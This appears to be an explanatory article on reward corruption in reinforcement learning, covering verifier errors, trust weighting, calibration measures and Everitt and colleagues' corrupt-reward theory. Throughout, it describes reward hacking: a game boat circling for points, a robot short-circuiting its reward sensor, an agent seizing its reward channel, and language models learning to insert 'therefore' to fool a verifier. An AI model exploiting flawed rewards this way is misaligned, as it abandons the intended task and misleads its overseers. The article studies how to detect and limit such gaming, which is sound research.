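# Calibrated skepticism in reinforcement learning when rewards are systematically wrong

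## Rewards that mislead a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Engineers use this method to make simulated robots walk, to train programs that play games and, more recently, to improve language models at mathematics and coding. Rewards can be wrong occasionally by accident, but they can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If the same bad behavior receives a high reward every time, the program learns that behavior. Under calibrated skepticism, one proposed solution, the program would learn how far to trust its rewards, give less weight to those that seem false, and restore the weight once the rewards are sound again.

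### How an agent learns from reward

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state and receives a reward. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a set of forces at the motors, and the reward the distance covered since the last step. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern systems, it is a neural network with adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. The network assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$.

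One step's reward matters less than the total. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an online tutorial, defines the return as the cumulative reward over a run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

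To improve a policy, the agent needs to know which of its actions helped. A high return proves little by itself, because the agent may have started from a good position. The useful quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected. Let $V(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its usual policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then goes back to that policy. The advantage is the difference:

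$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the robot usually collects another 50 points after reaching a certain posture. A long stride from that posture that leads to 58 points on average has an advantage of 8, and a stumble that leads to 45 has an advantage of −5.

Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into learning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update, an average over a batch of $N$ steps of experience:

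$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. It is multiplied by the estimated advantage $A_t$, which pushes the action's probability up if positive and down if negative, with more force when the advantage is larger in magnitude. Summing these products and dividing by $N$ gives their average, $g$. Training moves $\theta$ a small distance along $g$, collects new experience with the updated policy, and repeats.

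Reward enters this formula only through $A_t$. An undeserved reward raises the advantage just as a deserved one would, and nothing else in the update can correct it. But the advantage compares $Q$ with $V$, so errors do harm only when they favor some behavior over other behavior. If every step of every run gives ten points too many, and all runs have the same length, then $Q$ and $V$ rise by the same amount and the agent learns what it would have learned anyway.

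Two algorithms built on this update recur throughout the research on false rewards. The older is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman and colleagues wanted to take several update steps from each batch of experience, but found that doing so with the plain formula often changed the policy enough to ruin it. PPO therefore divides each action's new probability by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with a positive advantage starts at probability 0.10, it earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. This makes learning steadier but does not correct its direction, because the cap is the same for deserved and undeserved rewards. A consistent error can still build up over many batches.

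Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, adapts PPO to language models. Here the model is the agent, a prompt sets the state, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. PPO estimates the "expected" part of the advantage with a second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out that this network is typically about as large as the language model and costs a great deal of memory and computation. GRPO does without it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

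$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of four answers receive a reward of 1 and the other two receive 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the rewarded answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that users of GRPO often sample far more answers per prompt than users of other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

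The rewards in such training often come from a verifier, a program or model that scores each answer, for example by comparing the final result with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes this setup, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the basis of most open reasoning models. Part of its appeal is that checking an answer seems objective, which leaves the model little to exploit. But a verifier that compares text may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5". In a group of four answers, the correct answer "0.5" would then receive a negative advantage.

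### The boat that circled a lagoon

The video game CoastRunners is the standard example of a misleading reward. The player races a boat around a course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way and not directly for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who describe the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

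Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add that the agent did this "while losing every race". They use the case to distinguish two quantities that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. The true reward is what the designer intends, perhaps the boat's finishing position or time, and the observed reward is what the agent receives, here the points. In their model of the game, the two agree on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

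The agent learned correctly. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a series of small rewards meant to guide an agent toward a distant goal, and notes that they changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Circling earned more points than any normal race could, so longer training or a stronger algorithm would have given the agent no incentive to leave the lagoon.

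Reward corruption, in the broad sense used by Everitt and colleagues, means any difference between the observed and the true reward, whatever the cause. The boat is an example even though the game counted its points correctly and the mistake lay with the people who chose points as the measure. The same class includes equipment failures, as when a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. It also includes an agent that takes control of the channel through which its rewards arrive. Their mathematical model covers all of these cases with one function that turns true rewards into observed ones. The grouping makes sense from the agent's side, since in each case it receives a high number where the designer would have given a low one, and it can't tell from the number alone what produced it.

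### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some differences between true and observed reward do much less harm than the one in the lagoon example. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers that give a reward of 1 or 0. An error is random if, once the true reward is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the answer, as when a verifier reverses its verdict one time in five regardless of either. An error is systematic if it does depend on them, as when a verifier gives a 1 to every answer containing the word "therefore", right or wrong.

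More data reduces the effect of random error. If the verifier reverses one verdict in five at random, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.2. A single verdict may mislead, but after 100 answers of each kind the typical error in each average is about 0.04, and after 10,000 it is about 0.004, while the gap between the averages remains 0.6. That gap is smaller than the 1.0 a perfect verifier would give, so each verdict carries less information, but the ranking is still right. This holds only while the verifier reverses fewer than half of its verdicts. At exactly half, right and wrong answers both average 0.5, and the agent can learn nothing from the rewards. Above half, wrong answers earn more on average, and more data strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking.

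A wrong answer that contains "therefore" earns a reward of 1 the first time and each of the next 10,000 times. Its average observed reward is 1, with no variation, but its true reward is 0. More data does not improve the estimate, because every observation has the same error. Consistency is usually a sign of good measurement, but these false rewards are perfectly consistent. An agent that distrusted only erratic rewards would distrust the harmless verifier in the first example and trust this one.

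Training then makes the problem worse, because the agent produces its own data. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to a hard prompt, and the verifier accepts only the one that contains "therefore". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the accepted answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, so the word becomes more common in the next batch and earns more false rewards. This is why Egashira and colleagues distinguish random error, under which the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays constant throughout training, from systematic error, under which that share can change as the model changes. When errors are systematic, a low error rate measured before training does not guarantee a low rate later.

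As Gupta and Joshi note, a model can learn to avoid a systematic error or to trigger it. It can do neither with a random error. The direction of a systematic error therefore matters a great deal. If a verifier wrongly rejects "0.5", the model can learn to write "1/2" instead, which is also correct. If a verifier rewards the word "therefore", the model can learn to earn reward without solving the problem.

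### Trust that can fall and return

An agent in this position should doubt some of its rewards, but it sees only the observed reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning to Trust Experience*. In their setting, each experience has a hidden reliability that the agent never observes, and a single false reward can look exactly like a rare but genuine one. The agent's beliefs also affect its actions, and therefore the evidence it collects next. They argue that most work on robust learning addresses how to learn stably from an experience and leaves out the prior question of whether to learn from it at all. PPO's cap on policy changes addresses how to learn stably.

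Their answer is a trust weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the contribution of each experience to the policy-gradient update:

$$g_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

At $w = 1$ the agent learns from the experience as usual, at 0.3 the experience changes the policy 30 percent as much, and at 0 it has no effect. The agent estimates the weight from signs in its own learning, such as how much its policy keeps shifting. If $w$ is the same for every experience, it factors out of the average and changes only the speed of learning, so an agent that distrusts everything equally still ends up at the lagoon, a little later. To correct what the agent learns, the weight must be lower for false rewards than for sound ones.

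Zhang and colleagues use "calibrated skepticism" to describe a pattern in how an agent's trust in its rewards changes over time. While the rewards are misleading, trust falls and then settles at a reduced level above zero. When sound rewards return, trust rises again without being reset. An agent that cut its trust to zero would discard any good rewards mixed in with the bad, and an early misjudgment could become permanent.

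They apply the phrase to rewards they call systematically misleading, but they use "systematically" more loosely than the definition above. The errors are random in the experiment that gave rise to the phrase. During the corrupted phase, each reward has a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random number between −1 and 1, regardless of what the agent did. Some of their other tests come closer to the harder case. One reverses the sign of every reward early in training, which averaging cannot undo, and another corrupts rewards only in one region of states.

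Calibrated skepticism leaves three questions open. The first is how an agent can learn to discount false rewards when rewards may be its only evidence, and what further information it would need if they are not enough. The second is what "calibrated" should mean. A trust curve that dips and recovers has a sensible shape, but statistical calibration also requires that about 70 percent of the rewards an agent trusts at 0.7 be correct. The third is how to measure recovery once the rewards are correct again. The true return might climb back to its old level while trust stays low, or trust might recover while the policy still retains behavior learned from the false rewards. A claim that an agent has recovered therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity is measured and what level counts as recovery.

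## What calibrated trust in a reward means

Calibration is a property of probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which she gave a 70 percent chance. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state the general condition: among the cases that receive a given probability, the event should occur with a frequency close to that probability. For trust in rewards, the event is that the observed reward is correct. Let $c = 1$ if an observed reward equals the true reward and $c = 0$ if it does not. An agent's trust weight $w$ is calibrated if, for every value $t$ that it takes,

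$$P(c = 1 \mid w = t) = t$$

A weight that multiplies updates need not be a calibrated probability that the reward is correct. An engineer might set it to 0.3 only because smaller updates keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model that sorts experiences into two groups by how steadily the agent's policy has been behaving, and they weight each experience by the probability that it belongs to the steadier group. Only an experiment can show whether that probability also matches how often rewards are correct.

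### Testing trust against known errors

The agent cannot run the experiment because it never sees $c$, but an experimenter can run it by corrupting some rewards herself, logging which ones she changed, and later comparing the log with the agent's trust weights. With continuous rewards she also needs a tolerance, because a random replacement may be 0.49 when the true reward was 0.50, and an agent that trusts it has made no real mistake.

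A reliability diagram shows this comparison. The experimenter sorts the rewards into bins by trust and plots the share of correct rewards in each bin against the bin's average trust. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated trust, and points below it indicate too much trust. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that the diagram is sensitive to the choice of bins. They suggest isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down, as a more stable alternative.

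The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number, the average squared gap between trust and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes a way to split this score, dating from 1973, that separates calibration from usefulness. With $n_k$ rewards in bin $k$, average trust $\bar w_k$ and correct share $\bar c_k$ in that bin, and correct share $\bar c$ overall, the split is

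$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar w_k - \bar c_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar c_k - \bar c)^2 \;+\; \bar c(1-\bar c)$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how much the share of correct rewards varies between bins. The last term depends only on how common corruption is, so the agent cannot affect it by assigning trust differently. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the split is exact when trust values are replaced by their bin averages, but generally not for the original values.

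The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reward has more trust than a randomly chosen corrupted one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the agent tends to trust the corrupted rewards more.

The constructed example below has 1,000 rewards, 700 of them correct. In the last two rows, the agent splits the rewards into the same two groups, one of 600 with 540 correct and one of 400 with 160 correct.

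| Trust the agent assigns | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to every reward | No | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to every reward | Yes | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 to the better group, 0.4 to the worse | Yes | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 to the better group, 0.1 to the worse | No | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The agent in the last row is far too suspicious, and its Brier score is worse than that of the agent that trusts everything at 0.7. But it ranks rewards as well as the agent above it, and an experimenter with the log could repair it by mapping 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that a remapping that never reverses the order of two trust values leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from ties. No remapping can help the agent in the second row, because every reward would still get the same trust value.

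### Calibrated and useless

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its trust doesn't indicate which 300 rewards to doubt. Forecasting has the same problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, although sharper forecasts would be more useful for making decisions. It adds that sharper forecasts are also harder to calibrate.

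Systematic errors make it dangerous to calibrate trust only on average. Suppose the boat from the racing game spends 30 percent of its steps in the lagoon, where every reward is false, and the rest on the course, where every reward is correct. A trust of 0.7 everywhere is calibrated on average, but it is too high in the lagoon and too low on the course. The lagoon also still looks better than the course. Once training has drawn the boat into the lagoon for 90 percent of its steps, only 10 percent of its rewards are correct, and a trust of 0.7 is no longer calibrated even on average. A calibration test on one batch of experience is therefore weak evidence about later batches, and an experimenter has to repeat it as the policy changes.

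Averages over all rewards can hide even more. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use "global balance" for the weaker condition that the average probability equals the overall frequency. When each reward has a 30 percent chance of random replacement, as in the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, balance requires an average trust of about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues report trust in their reinforcement-learning results only as averages over time, which could at most establish balance, so the calibration of the trust weight itself remains untested. They do report a reliability diagram, a Brier score and an AUROC of 0.81, but for a separate experiment that uses how undecided an image classifier's predictions are to identify the part of training with wrong labels. They describe that score as informative but not perfectly calibrated.

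### How error rates shrink a reward

With rewards of 1 and 0, two numbers describe random error completely. FP is the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer receives a 1. FN is the false-negative rate, the chance that a right answer receives a 0. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the observed one. A wrong answer has $r^* = 0$ and earns FP on average. A right answer has $r^* = 1$ and earns 1 − FN on average. One straight line passes through both points:

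$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\,r^*$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this formula and build their corrections on it. The factor in front of $r^*$ is J:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

J is the average observed reward for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) identify it with Youden's index, an older measure of how well a test separates two classes. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. As Gupta and Joshi note, the constant FP drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so J alone scales what remains. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation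 σ, so the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ.

The formula holds only for random errors. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing "therefore", and that one wrong answer in ten contains the word. Overall, FP is 0.1 and J is 0.9, which looks excellent, but among answers containing the word, FP is 1 and J is 0. If training spreads the word to every wrong answer, the same verifier's overall J falls to 0.

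### What one verdict says about one answer

A verifier with FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.1 has J = 0.7. Suppose it grades 100 answers from a model that is right 30 percent of the time. Of the 30 right answers, it accepts 27 and rejects 3. Of the 70 wrong answers, it accepts 14 and rejects 56. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 27/41, or about 0.66, and a rejected answer with probability 3/59, or about 0.05.

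These are probabilities that the answer is correct, but calibrated trust is the probability that the reward is correct. A reward of 1 is correct when the answer is correct, so calibrated trust is 0.66. A reward of 0 is correct when the answer is wrong, so calibrated trust is 56/59, or about 0.95. Given these rates, a reward of 1 warrants much more doubt than a reward of 0.

Calibrated trust changes as the model improves. If 80 percent of its answers are right, the same verifier accepts 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100, and rejects 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Calibrated trust in a 1 rises to about 0.95, while calibrated trust in a 0 falls to about 0.67. On a hard prompt where only 2 percent of answers are right, calibrated trust in a 1 is about 0.08. The verifier has the same J in all three cases. Calibrated trust depends on the model and the prompt as well as the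 verifier, so no fixed trust weight stays calibrated throughout training.

### Giving doubtful rewards less weight

An agent that doubts its rewards can reduce their weight, correct them, or look for other evidence. Reducing the weight is the simplest, and the previous section showed that one constant weight only rescales the policy gradient. In practice it may not even slow the agent down, because of the optimizer, the part of the training code that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The usual choice is Adam. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it changes the parameter by

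$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where η sets the step size and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying every gradient by 0.3 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 0.3, and the factor cancels. An agent that has always trusted every reward at 0.3 thus learns at almost the same speed as one that trusts every reward completely, and reaches the lagoon at about the same time.

A change in trust does affect Adam's step size, but only temporarily. *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gradient's changing size enters the update because Adam's two averages, $m$ and $v$, adapt at different speeds. At the standard settings, $m$ adapts within a few dozen steps and $v$ over several thousand. If the gradients are otherwise steady, Adam's equations imply that when trust in every reward drops from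 1 to 0.3, the step size is 31 percent of normal after 50 steps, 46 percent after 1,000 and 97 percent after 5,000. If trust then returns to 1, the step size rises to about 2.8 times normal before it settles, so the agent briefly learns faster than one whose trust never dropped. Capping the size of gradients can reduce this overshoot. Nobody has reported these figures from an experiment with trust weights.

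Adam preserves differences in weight between experiences in the same batch, because it acts only after the batch has been averaged into a single gradient. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) demonstrates this with three data sources whose losses differed in scale. Under Adam, the model learned the largest-scale source to a set accuracy in about 10 steps and the smallest in about 105. When the loss no longer depended on scale, all three took about 10 steps. The largest-scale source loses its advantage if each source has its own Adam optimizer. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes scaling one task's gradients as ineffective in that design, and *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed that the scaling cancels out in a small experiment that multiplied one loss by 10 and another by 0.01. If an engineer gave each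 verifier its own optimizer, reducing the trust in one of them would have almost no lasting effect.

A constant weight on the reward does matter when the objective contains another term. Language model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shrinking the reward term makes this penalty relatively stronger, and Adam does not undo the change because only one of the two terms has shrunk. Uniform distrust therefore keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits both the damage from false rewards and the benefit from sound ones.

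### Correcting the reward

If the agent knows the error rates, it can solve the formula for the true reward. Cai and colleagues call the result a backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

With FP = 0.2 and J = 0.7, an observed 1 becomes about 1.14 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.29. No single answer has a true reward of 1.14, but the corrected rewards match the true rewards on average. A right answer averages 0.9 × 1.14 + 0.1 × (−0.29) = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 + 0.8 × (−0.29) = 0. However, the correction multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is about 2 here but would be 100 for a verifier with a J of 0.1.

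Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only FN. It replaces the advantage with FN after a reward of 1 and with FN − 1 after a reward of 0. In the example, these values are 0.1 and −0.9. The average value is then 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong answers, so the expected update still points in the correct direction without dividing by J.

GRPO can cancel both corrections because it standardizes rewards within each group. When the verifier accepts two of four answers, the corrected rewards of 1.14, 1.14, −0.29 and −0.29 have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues point this out and therefore update on their corrected values without standardizing them.

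The same algebra also limits what trust weights can do, although Cai and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. A binary reward takes only two values, so any signal computed from it alone is a linear function of the reward. Suppose the model in the example uses the calibrated weights 0.66 for accepted answers and 0.95 for rejected ones. Before standardization, the advantages are 0.59 and −0.41, and the weights change them to about 0.39 and −0.39. The gap between accepted and rejected answers shrinks from 1.00 to 0.78, so on average over many answers to the prompt, the update becomes smaller but keeps its direction. The weights are calibrated, and across all verdicts they distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.75. But they do not separate the 27 right answers that the verifier accepted from the 14 wrong ones. To separate those, the weights must depend on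 something other than the verdict, such as whether the answer contains "therefore".

### When the reward is upside down

If all of an agent's rewards are inverted, a trust weight of zero or more cannot correct them. For example, if the true rewards in a group are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the observed rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and every GRPO advantage has the wrong sign. A positive weight keeps the wrong signs, and a weight of zero stops learning.

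The two-answer model of Rad and colleagues makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability of the wrong answer, controlled by a single parameter $z$ that raises $p$ as it grows. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the wrong answer and $-p$ for the right one. With advantages of +1 and −1 and trust weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two answers contribute

$$w_1(+1)(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad w_2(-1)(-p) = w_2\,p$$

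Neither contribution can be negative, so $p$ never falls, whatever weights the agent chooses. In Zhang and colleagues' sign-reversal test, low trust can therefore reduce the damage from the reversed rewards, but it cannot make the agent learn the task from them.

A systematically wrong reward can still be informative. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) observes that a person who answers every question wrongly with complete confidence still earns the highest possible resolution, since anyone who knew of the reversal could recover every answer. The correction formula does this for rewards. A completely inverted verifier has FP = FN = 1 and J = −1, and the formula turns an observed 1 into 0 and an observed 0 into 1. Selective weights become somewhat useful again when the inversion is partial. If FP and FN are both 0.6, then J is −0.2, but 40 percent of the verdicts are correct,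 and an agent that could pick them out would learn in the right direction. The correction also works in this case, turning a 1 into −2 and a 0 into 3. But the agent must know that J is negative, because if it assumed a positive J, it would apply the same formula and still prefer the wrong answers. Estimating these rates from data is a separate problem.

### Looking for other evidence

A second verifier can help separate right answers from wrong ones among those the first accepted, which no reweighting of the first verdict could do. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates as the one in the worked example, and that the two make errors independently given the true reward. If both accept an answer, the probability that it is right rises from 0.66 to about 0.90. If the second rejects an answer that the first accepted, the probability falls to about 0.19.

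Extra checks take time and computation, and the error rates indicate where to use them. In the worked example, 14 of the 17 mistaken verdicts are false positives, all among the 41 accepted answers. A perfect check of those 41 would remove 82 percent of the errors and raise J from 0.7 to 0.9. Cai and colleagues recheck rejected answers instead, because their main verifier is a set of rules that often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. They send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model.

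The benefit depends on how independent the verifiers' errors are. If both verifiers accept any answer that contains "therefore", their agreement on such an answer provides no new evidence that it is right.

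## What rewards alone cannot teach, and what extra evidence changes

An agent that knows its rewards are inverted can undo the inversion. Everitt and colleagues proved that it cannot learn about the inversion from rewards alone, no matter how many it collects. They also worked out what further evidence would be enough to detect it, and how an agent can limit the damage without that evidence.

### A decision process with two rewards

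Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function $C$, which turns true rewards into observed ones, and call the result a corrupt reward MDP. If $R^*(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, the agent observes

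$$\tilde R(s) = C_s(R^*(s))$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. A given state always produces the same observed reward, so the model covers systematic errors but not random ones.

The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. It may base each action on its whole history of states, actions and observed rewards. Its score is the true reward it collects, which it never sees. Let $G_\mu(\pi)$ be the true reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to collect in world $\mu$ over $t$ steps. The policy's regret is its shortfall against the best policy for someone who knows $\mu$:

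$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_\mu(\pi') - G_\mu(\pi)$$

Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all possible worlds. If good racing earns a true reward of 1 per step and circling the lagoon earns none, a boat that circles for 1,000 steps has a regret of 1,000, however many points it scores.

### The mirrored world

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimization.

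The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take any world $\mu$, with true reward $R^*$ and corruption $C$. Its mirror $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and movements, but its true reward is $1 - R^*(s)$ and its corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel in the observed reward:

$$C^-_s(1-R^*(s)) = C_s(R^*(s))$$

The agent therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both. At each step the two true rewards add up to 1, so over $t$ steps

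$$G_\mu(\pi) + G_{\mu^-}(\pi) = t$$

Let $M$ be the most true reward that any policy can collect in $\mu$, and $m$ the least. The policy that collects least in $\mu$ collects most in the mirror, namely $t - m$. Adding the regrets of policy $\pi$ in the two worlds gives

$$[M - G_\mu(\pi)] + [(t - m) - G_{\mu^-}(\pi)] = M - m$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have in $\mu$. Since the two regrets add up to this amount, at least one of them must be at least half of it. Applying the argument to the world where $M - m$ is largest completes the proof.

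The house robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower illustrates the result. Suppose it can shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for either. In one world only baking has a true reward of 1, and in the other only showering does. If the robot bakes for 70 of 100 steps, its regret is 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. Splitting its time evenly gives a regret of 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee less.

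The same construction applies to a verifier. In the earlier example, the model was right 30 percent of the time and the verifier had FP = 0.2, FN = 0.1 and J = 0.7. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" gives a model that is right 70 percent of the time and a verifier with FP = 0.9, FN = 0.8 and J = −0.7. The verifier accepts the same 41 percent of answers in both cases, so no number of verdicts can reveal the sign of J.

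An engineer might object that nobody builds a reward that is wrong everywhere, and Everitt and colleagues accept much of this. They call their theorem unsurprising, because if no kind of corruption is ruled out, observed rewards have no connection to true ones. The proof shows that the connection has to come from an assumption or from other evidence.

A general preference for simple explanations may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. Behavior depends on both a person's goals and how well they plan, and observation alone cannot separate the two. They found that even a reasonable bias toward simplicity does not distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to high regret. Their result concerns human preferences,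 so it supports the point about reward channels only by analogy.

### What a trust score can detect

The proof by Everitt and colleagues limits any trust weight that an agent computes only from its own history, though they do not discuss such weights. The agent has the same history in both mirrored worlds, so it computes the same weights. But if rewards are 0 or 1, every reward that is correct in one world is false in the other. If 70 percent of the rewards given a weight of 0.7 are correct in one world, only 30 percent are correct in the other.

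The effect on the earlier measures is severe. The agent that assigned trust of 0.9 and 0.4 to its two groups of rewards had a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79. In the mirrored world, the same weights give a Brier score of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.21. For a single reward with trust $w$, the squared error averaged over the two worlds is

$$\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{2} \ge 0.25$$

An agent that trusts every reward at 0.5 reaches 0.25. So no score based on history alone can do better, averaged over a mirrored pair, than always using 0.5.

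Such a score can still detect inconsistency. If the true reward of a state is fixed and the agent observes 1 on one visit and 0.2 on the next, at least one observation is wrong. The random replacements in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment create many such conflicts, but there is no conflict to detect when a lagoon gives the same false reward on every lap.

A conflict between observations also doesn't reveal which one to believe. If all rewards reverse halfway through training, the agent can tell that something changed, but not whether the false rewards came before or after the change, or whether the task itself changed. Zhang and colleagues' agent relies on an assumption about the corruption, that misleading rewards unsettle its policy. Experiments with self-monitoring agents can test this assumption in particular tasks. It fails for a boat that has settled into a steady circle, because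 the boat's policy is stable despite the misleading rewards.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Designers can usually rule out most of the worlds in the No Free Lunch theorem, so Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is limited. Some states may be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have made sure the rewards are correct. At most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of each error instead, but the boat and shower examples would both violate such a limit.

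They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and good rewards are plentiful. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even here, an ordinary agent that maximizes observed reward can end up in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues compare it with a more careful agent, which starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these by Bayes' rule, and maximizes the true reward it expects. This agent treats observed reward purely as evidence. If it learned that a state's high reward was probably false, it would avoid the state. Their Theorem 16 nevertheless shows that both agents can suffer a long-run regret per step of

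$$1 - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $|S_{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states.

Suppose an agent has ten risky states to choose from, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and knows that at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting each state once, it has learned all it can from the rewards, because later visits only repeat the same numbers. It then settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. If it finds a perfect 1.0 suspicious, it might choose the state with an observed reward of 0.9. But in one world consistent with these observations, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. The agent then loses 0.9 at every step. A similar world exists for any other choice, and with 100 states the loss rises to 0.99.

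Doubt changes where this agent settles but gives it no new information. Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to what they call self-observation, meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, no evidence from other states can contradict it.

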